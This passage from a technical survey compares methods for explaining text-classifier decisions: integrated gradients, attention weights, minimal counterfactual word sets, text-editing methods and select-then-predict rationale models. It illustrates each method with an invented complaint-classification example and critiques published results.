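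Removing one word at a time gave the same zeros in the previous section. The two methods also agree on the variant that needs both words, s = 0.1 + 0.8ab, where each word has a gradient of 0.8. A zero gradient correctly describes the effect of a slight change in a word, but a classifier can rely on a word without being sensitive to such a change. This limits a common argument for gradient methods. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people often consider them more faithful than attention because they track the model's sensitivity directly.

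### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that is supposed to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input. For entry i of an input x with baseline x′, the attribution is

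IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the score and α is the fraction of the distance covered. A word's attribution is the sum over the entries of its embedding.

For the kettle message, the baseline is a = b = 0. At fraction α of the way from the baseline to the message, both a and b equal α, so the gradient for "refund" is 0.8(1 − α). It falls steadily from 0.8 to 0, averaging 0.4, so "refund" gets 0.4, as does "broken". The two add up to 0.8, which is the rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

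The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, so users can check the approximation by comparing the total with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of it. With 20 points, their formula gives each word in the kettle message 0.38, for a total of 0.76, exactly 5% short.

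These attributions equal the Shapley values and, like them, are the same for the variant that needs both words. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ. Most points on the straight line don't correspond to any text, since no message contains half of the word "refund". Consider another smooth classifier:

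s = 0.1 + 0.8[a + (1 − a)b²].

It gives every real message the same score as before, so the Shapley values are still 0.4 each, but integrated gradients now gives 0.53 to "refund" and 0.27 to "broken". Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Their method meets this requirement only when the networks also agree on the half-words, which don't matter to a user who wants to know how a classifier treats real messages. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path intended to be more representative of real text.

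### Choosing a baseline for text

Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the right total, but that total depends on the baseline. A black picture is a natural baseline for images. No word has the same role in language, so people use a vector of zeros, the padding token that fills short texts up to a standard length, or the mask token that stands for a hidden word during the training of models such as BERT.

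Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline for integrated gradients. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance, though they conceded that it isn't a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reported no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients of a question-answering model and suggested that the zero baseline may be the cause. This is weak evidence against the baseline, because a faithful heat-map needn't have a pattern that people recognise.

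Two papers prefer the mask token to the padding token as a baseline, for almost opposite reasons. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained and so might lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suggests that training may have changed it. It also reports the model's output at each baseline, which should be near zero. The output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding for texts of 100 tokens, 0.48 and 0.97 for ten tokens, and 1.36 and 1.40 for a single token. So the mask token is close to neutral in a long text but not in one as short as the kettle message.

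A poor baseline can hide part of the effect. Suppose the padding embedding lies halfway towards "broken", so the baseline is a = 0 and b = 0.5. The baseline then scores 0.5, which leaves only 0.4 to explain. Each word gets 0.2 instead of 0.4, but the completeness check still passes.

The mask token also suits some models better than others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an attribution is faithful only if it rests on the kinds of changes that occurred in the model's training data. BERT's training texts had some words masked, but never all of them, and models trained only to predict the next word usually have no mask token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves special markers, such as the one that opens a text, unchanged in the baseline, so that they get an attribution of zero.

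Sequential integrated gradients stays closer to real text by masking one word at a time and leaving the others in place. But by completeness, a word's attribution then equals the change in the score when only that word is masked. For the kettle message, this change is 0 for both "refund" and "broken", so the saturation problem returns.

### Why people read attention as an explanation

An attention layer gives each token's representation hₜ a weight αₜ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The classifier computes its score from the weighted sum, Σ αₜhₜ. A weight of 0.6 on "refund" does not necessarily mean that the word accounts for 60% of the decision, though it is easy to read it that way. The model produces the weights with every prediction, without extra computation, and by 2019 researchers often displayed them as heat-maps.

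This reading has two problems. A large weight on a representation that barely affects the score explains little. The weight also applies to hₜ rather than to the word itself. Many of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention, so the representation at "kettle" may carry information about "refund". Sundararajan and colleagues had warned in 2017 that attention leaves out the other routes by which a token can influence such a network.

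### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTMs on seven binary classification tasks, as well as on question answering and natural language inference. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the classification tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately before attention, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

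They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the score at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by 0.006. They also searched each text for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the score by no more than 0.01, and often found weights almost as different as their measure allows. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as belonging to diabetic patients, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the score.

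The correlations are weaker evidence against attention than they seem. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leaving words out are not the ground truth. They point out that these two measures agree better with each other than either does with attention, but both measures can fail in the same way. On the kettle message, both give 0 to every word, so attention of 0.5 on "refund" and 0.5 on "broken" would disagree with them and be more informative. However, the high correlations for the simple network suggest that the mixing of words is a large part of the problem.

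The altered weights show that more than one heat-map can be compatible with the same score. This doesn't make the original heat-map false. If "refund" and "broken" have equally strong representations, all the attention could move from one to the other without changing the complaint score, and each heat-map would highlight a word that is enough by itself. Moving attention from "waste" to "was" is more troubling, because "was" by itself expresses no opinion of the film. The network's representation of "was" presumably already contained information about the reviewer's opinion from the surrounding words.

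Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the representations that enter the attention layer. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In networks that weigh whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision.

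Another test removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information across words or sentences before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

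This test is more convincing than a correlation because it doesn't depend on gradients being right. If a smaller set of removals changes the decision, the set chosen by attention wasn't the smallest, however the smaller one was found. But the test doesn't show whether attention identifies the right words in the original text. As Serrano and Smith note, it also defines importance strictly, counting an item as important only if removing it helps to change the top category.

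Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. Choosing new weights separately for each text allows so much freedom that some would be expected to leave the scores unchanged. In their view, a fairer test is to train a second network that gives the same scores as the original but has different attention across all the texts.

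Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such adversaries on four tasks. The adversaries' attention weights were very different from the originals', yet their average scores differed by only 0.014 to 0.036, and they classified about as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

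| Task | Original network | Same network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On the film sentences, and on two news tasks later dropped from the study, learned attention improved the classifier's score by less than 0.01 over equal weights. If a network works nearly as well with equal weights, it is not surprising that its learned weights can be changed with little effect on its predictions.

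The guide test shows only that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, while the adversary's weights mostly don't. Weights chosen by human annotators might guide the simple network just as well, even though they would contain no information about the BiLSTM. The comparison also used more extreme adversaries than those that had matched the original's accuracy. On the diabetes task, this adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690.

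The adversaries are evidence against attention only if networks that make the same predictions also reach them in the same way, which is the model assumption described earlier. An adversary trained to have different attention may work differently, in which case its heat-map should differ from the original network's.

The two sides disagreed less about faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and said this should give pause to anyone who wants the one true explanation from attention. They defended attention as one possible explanation and pointed out that the finding did not affect prior work that sought only plausible rationales.

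### Comparisons on transformer classifiers

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which apply attention in many layers, with several sets of weights in each, so there is no single heat-map to extract. Researchers commonly average the weights in the last layer or use attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes whether attention is a faithful explanation as contested, and notes that the earlier experiments may not apply to models that generate text.

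Recent results mostly favour other methods over attention. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) compared SHAP with last-layer attention on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, using IMDb reviews and tweets labelled for hate speech. They masked the one, three or five tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. Masking SHAP's tokens changed confidence more in all 24 comparisons. With five tokens masked in the IMDb reviews, confidence changed by 39 to 49 percentage points for SHAP and 26 to 33 for attention.

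The results are impressively consistent, but the test resembles SHAP's own procedure, which also hides tokens and records how the score changes. The test also counts a rise in confidence as much as a fall. The best hate-speech classifier was right 91.3% of the time, while always answering "not hate" would have been right about 94% of the time, so none of these classifiers would be worth deploying.

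*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes gradient methods. It uses RoBERTa on HateXplain, and the multilingual transformer XLM-R on BullySent, a set of abusive and ordinary posts that mix Hindi and English. It reports how much the model's confidence falls after removing either a fixed number of top tokens or all tokens above a threshold.

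| Method | HateXplain, fixed number | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, fixed number | BullySent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is the most faithful, but they trained a separate classifier for each method, rewarding it when that method's explanations matched the words that annotators had marked. A larger fall may therefore come from a classifier that depends on fewer words rather than from a better explanation. A threshold may also remove more tokens for one method than for another, which could account for the jump from 0.41 to 0.82. LIME used only 128 altered texts, compared with its default of 5,000. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales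 for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), attention trained to match annotators had a comprehensiveness of 0.417, lower than LIME's on a BERT classifier.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested attributions by swapping words instead of deleting them. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, replaced the group with another, and measured how much the toxicity score changed. A good attribution should give the group words more importance in comments where the swap changes the score more. On BERT, attributions computed by removing words one at a time tracked the score changes best. On Qwen3-4B, a language model asked to classify the comments, gradient-based methods that used the L2 norm did best.

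Attention did worse than the gradient methods that used the norm, but better than the same methods using the mean. So whether gradients beat attention depended on how they were reduced to a single number. The test somewhat favours the norm, because it measures how much a word matters and not in which direction. Wang and colleagues also found that a method's score on standard faithfulness measures did not determine how well it detected bias.

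Those measures also disagree about which gradient method is best. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, though not attention, on an XLM-RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. Plain gradients scored best on soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, which partly disrupt tokens instead of deleting them. On soft comprehensiveness, they scored 0.251, compared with 0.116 for integrated gradients and 0.095 for DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline. But on a measure of how quickly accuracy falls as the top tokens are dropped, DeepLIFT was best and plain gradients were worst. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the most faithful method overall, "particularly on soft metrics", although their own table puts plain gradients first on both soft metrics.

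## Finding the words whose removal changes the decision

An attribution doesn't directly show which words would have to be removed to change the category. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, proposed searching for those words directly. They tried this on a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages.

### Minimal sets of words

Suppose a classifier C puts a document D in category c. In Martens and Provost's definition, an explanation is a set E of words that meets three conditions:

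1. Every word in E occurs in D.
2. C(D \ E) ≠ c. Deleting all the words in E changes the category.
3. C(D \ E′) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E. Deleting only some of the words does not change it.

The last condition, minimality, keeps out irrelevant words, so the explanation of the kettle message is {refund, broken}, without "kettle". For the variant classifier that needs both words, the message has two explanations, {refund} and {broken}. The two classifiers therefore have different explanations, although their Shapley values were identical.

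A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. Suppose a linear classifier scores a four-word text 4.5 above the threshold, and the words contribute 3, 2, 1 and 1. Deleting the words worth 3 and 2 lowers the score by 5 and changes the category. Deleting the words worth 3, 1 and 1 does the same, and deleting only some of those three would not be enough, so they are also a minimal explanation, though a longer one.

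The definition suits categories that require evidence, such as "complaint" or "hate speech". A message usually counts as "not a complaint" because it lacks such evidence, so there may be no words whose removal would change the decision. Martens and Provost treat this case as a separate problem.

### How SEDC searches

Trying every set of words, from smallest to largest, will find the smallest explanation, but it is slow. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, ran this kind of search on a classifier that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. For someone who had watched 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to find an explanation containing six of them.

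Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, tests the most promising sets first:

1. Delete each word by itself and record the score. If the category changes, that word is an explanation.
2. From the sets that have not changed the category, take the one whose deletion lowered the score most. Make new sets by adding each of the text's other words to it.
3. Discard any new set that contains an explanation already found, since it can't be minimal.
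4. Test the remaining new sets, record any explanations, and return to step 2. Stop after 30 rounds.

On the kettle message, all three single deletions leave the score at 0.9, so the scores don't determine which word SEDC expands first. If it expands "refund", it tests {refund, broken}, gets a score of 0.1, and finds the explanation. If it expands "kettle", it gets two more sets that score 0.9 and has to choose again. If it then adds "broken" to {kettle, refund}, the category changes and SEDC records the whole message as an explanation. Step 3 does not prevent this, because the search has not yet found {refund, broken}. Martens and Provost therefore suggest a final check that removes unnecessary words from each explanation, although they never needed it in their experiments.

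The lack of guidance matters more in longer texts. In a message of 100 different words that include "refund" and "broken", only two of the 100 starting points lead directly to the explanation, and each wrong choice adds nearly 100 more sets with the same score. If SEDC breaks ties at random, more than half the time it will use up its 30 rounds without finding the pair.

### Why the guarantee covers only linear classifiers

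Martens and Provost proved that SEDC finds a smallest explanation, if there is one, when a linear classifier chooses between two categories. Such a classifier computes

f(D) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not, and βⱼ is the word's weight. Deleting a word that is present always lowers the score by βⱼ, whatever else is missing. SEDC therefore deletes the word with the largest contribution, then adds the next largest, and so on until the category changes. Say this takes k words.

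No set of words smaller than the one SEDC found can be an explanation. The words in a smaller set could not contribute more in total than the same number of top-ranked words, and SEDC had already deleted that many top-ranked words without changing the category. Deleting the smaller set would therefore not change it either.

The proof also works when xⱼ is a word count or a weighted count, because each word's contribution is still fixed. It covers logistic regression too, because converting a linear score into a probability doesn't change the order of the scores. It does not cover classifiers that combine several linear models to choose among several categories.

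In a nonlinear classifier, a word's contribution depends on which other words are present, as with "refund" and "broken". A word that seems unimportant in the first round can therefore belong to the smallest explanation, while SEDC focuses its search on words with a larger immediate effect.

A better search can't remove this difficulty in every case. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k yes-or-no features can change a model's decision. For linear models and decision trees, an algorithm can answer in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For neural networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases. This result concerns the worst case,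 so many individual texts may still be easy. The problem they studied also allows features to be switched on, which corresponds to adding words.

We can avoid the flat start for nonlinear classifiers that are monotone, meaning that adding a word can never turn a complaint into a non-complaint. The kettle classifier is monotone. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) designed an algorithm for monotone models in *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*. It finds all the smallest explanations by working through an equivalent decision tree, building only the branches it needs.

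For the kettle classifier, the tree might check whether "refund" is present and, if not, whether "broken" is. The algorithm removes "refund", then "broken", and reaches "not a complaint" without having to consider "kettle". If the explanation stays small and few single-word changes can reverse any one decision, the number of times the algorithm runs the classifier grows only with the logarithm of the number of words. Blanc and colleagues' work is theoretical, though, and a classifier that handles negation is not monotone, because adding "not" can reverse its decision.

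### What "correct by construction" covers

Martens and Provost do not consider accuracy a major concern because, by definition, deleting the words in an explanation changes the category. Anyone with access to the classifier can confirm this by running it on the text without those words, which is a more direct check than any attribution allows. But the guarantee covers only how the classifier labels the original text and versions of it that lack some or all of these words.

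A decision can have many minimal explanations. Suppose a classifier calls a message a complaint if it contains at least five words from a list of ten, and a message contains all ten. Deleting any six of them changes the category, so there are 210 equally correct explanations. A reader who sees only one will probably conclude that the other four words did not matter.

There may also be no explanation to find. If a classifier labels even an empty text a complaint, deleting words may never change the category. This is probably why, in Ramon and colleagues' tests on data from the photo site Flickr, three search methods each explained fewer than 29% of a neural network's decisions. The items had only about three features each, so the methods are very unlikely to have missed many explanations.

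The guarantee also doesn't protect against the problem of broken sentences. Martens and Provost used support vector machine classifiers that worked from weighted word counts and ignored word order. For such a classifier, a text with missing words is just a shorter text. A transformer also uses word order, so it may change its decision because the remaining text is garbled. The deleted words would still meet all three conditions, even if they had little to do with the original decision.

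### Using LIME and SHAP to guide the search

Ramon and colleagues replaced SEDC's search with a ranking. Their methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, compute LIME or SHAP scores for the text, then delete words one after another, starting with the highest score, until the category changes. With the LIME scores given earlier for the kettle message, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.14, LIME-C stops after deleting "refund" and "broken". LIME tests texts with several words missing, so it can detect the effect that SEDC's single deletions miss.

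If sampling noise put "kettle" in second place, LIME-C would return all three words. A poor ranking makes the explanation longer than necessary, but deleting the returned words still changes the category, which LIME-C checks by running the classifier on the text without them.

Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 data sets, three of them text and the rest records of behaviour such as Facebook Likes. They limited SEDC to 50 rounds and allowed explanations of up to 30 features. For a neural network trained on the Facebook data, SEDC explained 70% of the decisions, LIME-C 93% and SHAP-C 90%. Ramon and colleagues attribute SEDC's failures to cases like the kettle message, where no single deletion changes the score and the algorithm has to pick a feature at random.

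They recommend LIME-C for its consistency, but SEDC did better in their tests on text. With nonlinear support vector machines, SEDC explained all the tweets in two of the collections and 99.5% of the newsgroup posts in the third. Its explanations had the same median length as those of the other two methods, and it was faster, taking a median of 0.09 seconds for a newsgroup post compared with 2.16 for LIME-C and 2.53 for SHAP-C. These results may not hold for transformers, whose scores may be flatter at high confidence.

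### FRED and the size of the drop

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, which also looks for a small set of words but doesn't require their removal to change the category. FRED makes about 3,000 altered copies of the text, changing each word with probability one half. For each candidate set, it subtracts the average score of the copies that lack those words from the average over all copies. It returns the smallest set whose drop is at least a chosen fraction of the overall average, 15% by default.

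For the kettle message, the average score over all eight combinations of words is 0.7. The average over the combinations without "refund" is 0.5, a drop of 0.2, or 29% of the overall average. With its default setting, FRED therefore returns a single word, "refund" or "broken", although deleting either one alone does not change the score of the actual message. If the required drop is 50%, FRED returns both words, so the explanation depends on a threshold that is separate from the classifier's own.

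FRED can mask a word or replace it with another of the same part of speech. If the word expresses an opinion, the replacement expresses the opposite one, so "great" might become "awful". Replacement produces more natural text than masking, but some of the drop may come from the new word rather than the loss of the old one.

Lopardo and colleagues report that FRED is more faithful than its competitors. On IMDb film reviews classified by RoBERTa, its masking version had a comprehensiveness of 0.249, compared with 0.219 for LIME. But the masking version's explanations contained 6.9% of the words in a review, compared with 3.8% for LIME, and deleting more words usually lowers the classifier's score more. The replacement version of FRED also used 3.8%, and its comprehensiveness was 0.209, slightly below LIME's.

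### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Another way to avoid broken sentences is to rewrite the text until the predicted category changes. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduces a method that first trains a language model to fill gaps in texts so that they fit a given category. To explain a decision, MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to blank out, has the language model fill the gaps to fit the other category, and runs the classifier on the results. It searches for the smallest share of words it can blank out and still change the decision.

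MiCE changed the decisions of a RoBERTa classifier on all 5,000 IMDb reviews tested, altering 17% of the words on average. Some of the edits showed that the classifier used numerical ratings as a shortcut. In one enthusiastic review, MiCE changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and left the praise intact, and the classifier switched to "negative". Ross and colleagues also examined 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of a review. To make these reviews negative, MiCE removed some tokens unusually often, including "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". Deletion alone might well not have revealed the shortcut, since the classifier would probably still label a glowing review with no rating as positive.

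Replacement removes some words and adds others, so the reader can't tell which change affected the decision. If an editor turns "refund broken kettle" into "lovely new kettle" and the category changes, the cause could be that "broken" was removed or that "lovely" was added. MiCE also stops at the first edit that works, so some of its changes may be unnecessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, and attribute this to the time the search takes, which is already about 15 seconds per review.

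Other editors rely less on the classifier. Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on existing pairs of original and edited sentences. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes how users can request a type of change, such as negation, and mark where to make it. Polyjuice writes its edits without using the classifier, which only helps to select among them afterwards. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore considers its standing as an explanation method somewhat questionable. An edit that passes the selection does change the decision, so it is as true as one from MiCE. However, Polyjuice may never propose the change that matters, such as removing "kettle" for a classifier that responds only to that word. *TIGTEC* (2023) also objects that many classification tasks have no edited pairs to train on.

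More recent methods have large language models write the edits, sometimes to explain their own classifications. *iFlip* (2026), which refines its edits through repeated feedback, evaluates the edits by how often the category changes, how similar the new text is in meaning, and how fluent it is. None of these measures tests whether every change was necessary. A paraphrase that alters every word can be fluent and close in meaning without showing the reader which alteration changed the category.

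### Do importance weights explain decisions?

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) extend Martens and Provost's definition beyond text. They set a feature to a replacement value, such as the average, instead of deleting a word. They argue that importance weights don't explain why a system made a decision. Most weights explain a score, and a feature can have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision.

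For example, suppose we change the kettle classifier so that messages with "refund" or "broken" score 0.9 if they also contain "kettle" and 0.5 if they don't. All other messages still score 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, every message gets the same category as before. But the Shapley values are now 0.27 for each of the three words, so "kettle" seems as important as "refund", although it never affects a decision.

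Computing the weights for the decision itself, counted as 1 for "complaint" and 0 otherwise, solves that problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, using three rules that translate to the kettle message as follows:

| Messages that count as complaints | Shapley values for "refund", "broken", "kettle" | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| those with "refund" or "broken" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {refund, broken} |
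| those with both "refund" and "broken" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {refund}, {broken} |
| those with only "refund", only "broken" or all three words | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {refund}, {broken}, {kettle} |

Under the last rule, "kettle" has a weight of 0, yet deleting it changes the decision. The weight is 0 because adding "kettle" turns some word combinations into complaints and others into non-complaints, and these effects cancel out in the average. The rule is contrived, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues found something similar in a system that chose which households to ask for donations. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative weight in the model that predicted the donation, but it appeared in all six explanations they found for contacting that household.

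They also found the difference between the first two rules in a simulated lending system. One applicant could have got a loan by either asking for less money or having a higher income. When they made the system stricter, the applicant needed both. The amount requested and the income each had a Shapley value of 0.5 for the refusal before and after the change, so the applicant could not tell from these values that the requirements had changed.

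The argument is convincing for someone who wants to know how to get a different decision, but it is weaker as a general case against weights. Averaging causes the loss of information, and not all attributions average. Removing one word at a time, for example, distinguishes the first two rules, as the earlier comparison showed. The score can also matter in itself. If the shop answers the highest-scoring complaints first, "kettle" moves a message up the queue in the modified classifier. The Shapley value of 0.27 reflects this effect, but the minimal explanation, {refund, broken}, leaves it out.

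Minimal explanations also depend on what replaces the missing information. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced a loan applicant's details with the averages for all borrowers, they found 15 explanations for the refusal. When they instead used values a model predicted from the applicant's other details, they found only one, an income $32,926 lower than expected.

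## Classifiers built to show their reasons

The methods so far explain classifiers that are already trained. Another approach is to build the classifier so that its explanation is a step in the decision. The explanation then comes before the decision, unlike rules extracted from a trained model or reasons that a language model is asked to write out. A select-then-predict model selects some of the words and classifies the text using only those words. A concept bottleneck model scores the text on a list of named concepts and classifies it from the scores.

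### Selecting words before deciding

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. A predictor receives only the selected words and computes the score. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Both networks learn by reducing a cost:

cost = (predicted score − correct score)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

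where zₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if not, and the last sum runs over neighbouring pairs of words. The λ₁ term charges for every selected word. The λ₂ term charges each time the selection starts or stops within the text, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Suppose the predictor is the invented classifier, the correct score for "refund broken kettle" is 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.05 and 0.02.

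| Selected words | Error | Length | Fragmentation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| broken | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| refund, broken | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| refund, broken, kettle | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 |
| kettle | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Selecting "refund" alone gives the lowest penalty, so training would push the selector to leave out "broken", although that word would also have been enough. "Refund" has a lower penalty than "broken" only because it is at the edge of the message, where a selection has one boundary instead of two.

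Training the selector is hard because each word is either in or out. Networks learn from gradients, and a tiny adjustment to the selector usually changes none of its choices, so the cost stays the same and the gradient is zero. The average cost over all possible selections does change smoothly, but a review of 145 words, the average length in the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them. They therefore drew a few selections at random and estimated the gradient from

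E[cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ],

where θ stands for the selector's parameters and p(z | x) is the probability of selection z for text x. In effect, training makes the cheap selections more likely. These estimates are noisy, and many later models instead use the Gumbel-softmax, which approximates each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 so that gradients can pass through it. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe a further "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent.

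For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the words that Lei and colleagues' best selector picked came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model. This shows that the selector picked words from the right part of the review, but not that those words determined the rating.

The two pairs of researchers who had argued over attention in 2019 then collaborated on a simpler design called FRESH. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, train the parts separately:

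1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score each text's tokens with an attribution method, such as the classifier's attention weights, and keep the highest. A selector can learn to reproduce these choices.
3. Train a new predictor on the selected tokens only.

This removes the noisy gradients and the circular dependency. The attribution method doesn't have to be faithful to the first classifier. If it picks useless tokens, the new predictor will be less accurate, but it can still use only those tokens.

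### What the selector knows

Advocates call such models faithful by construction because the predictor never sees the unselected words. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) cite this "certification of exclusion", the guarantee that unselected words contributed nothing to the prediction, as the design's unique advantage. The guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole classifier, because the selector reads every word and its choice of words can encode the answer.

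*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that works well for the shop. Suppose every message contains one comma and one full stop. The selector picks the full stop if the message contains "refund" or "broken", and the comma otherwise.

| Message | Selected token | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refund please, broken kettle. | . | complaint |
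| Thanks, lovely kettle. | , | not a complaint |

The predictor has learned that a full stop means a complaint. It is always right, and its rationale is as short as possible. The cost function encourages this because it penalizes a full stop less than a five-word phrase that describes the fault. But if the customer deletes "refund" and "broken", the selector switches to the comma and the category changes. Those two words therefore decided the outcome, even though they were certified as contributing nothing because they were outside the rationale.

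*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* gives a formal test for this. According to that paper (2024), a selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label:

p(y | selected words, chosen by this selector) ≠ p(y | selected words).

If half of all messages are complaints, a message that contains a full stop has a 50% chance of being a complaint, but the chance is 100% if the selector picked the full stop.

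The definition also covers selectors that seem harmless. For example, a selector might pick "refund" or "broken" when either appears in the message, and "kettle" otherwise. Many messages that contain "kettle" are complaints, but none of those for which the selector picks "kettle" are, so this choice also reveals the label. A short rationale probably cannot avoid this for "not a complaint", because that label depends on the absence of certain words, which the predictor can confirm only by seeing the whole message.

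Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether leaks of this kind occur in practice. They trained a separate network to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected tokens, without the tokens themselves. These are the percentages it got right:

| Data set | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
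| Film reviews (IMDb) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |

Separate training seems to reduce the leak on most of these tasks but doesn't remove it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the predictor might not use this information. Some of the leak could also come from the texts themselves. For example, if critics tend to put their harshest words in the last line, the positions of the selected words would differ between good and bad reviews even if the selector weren't encoding the label in its choices.

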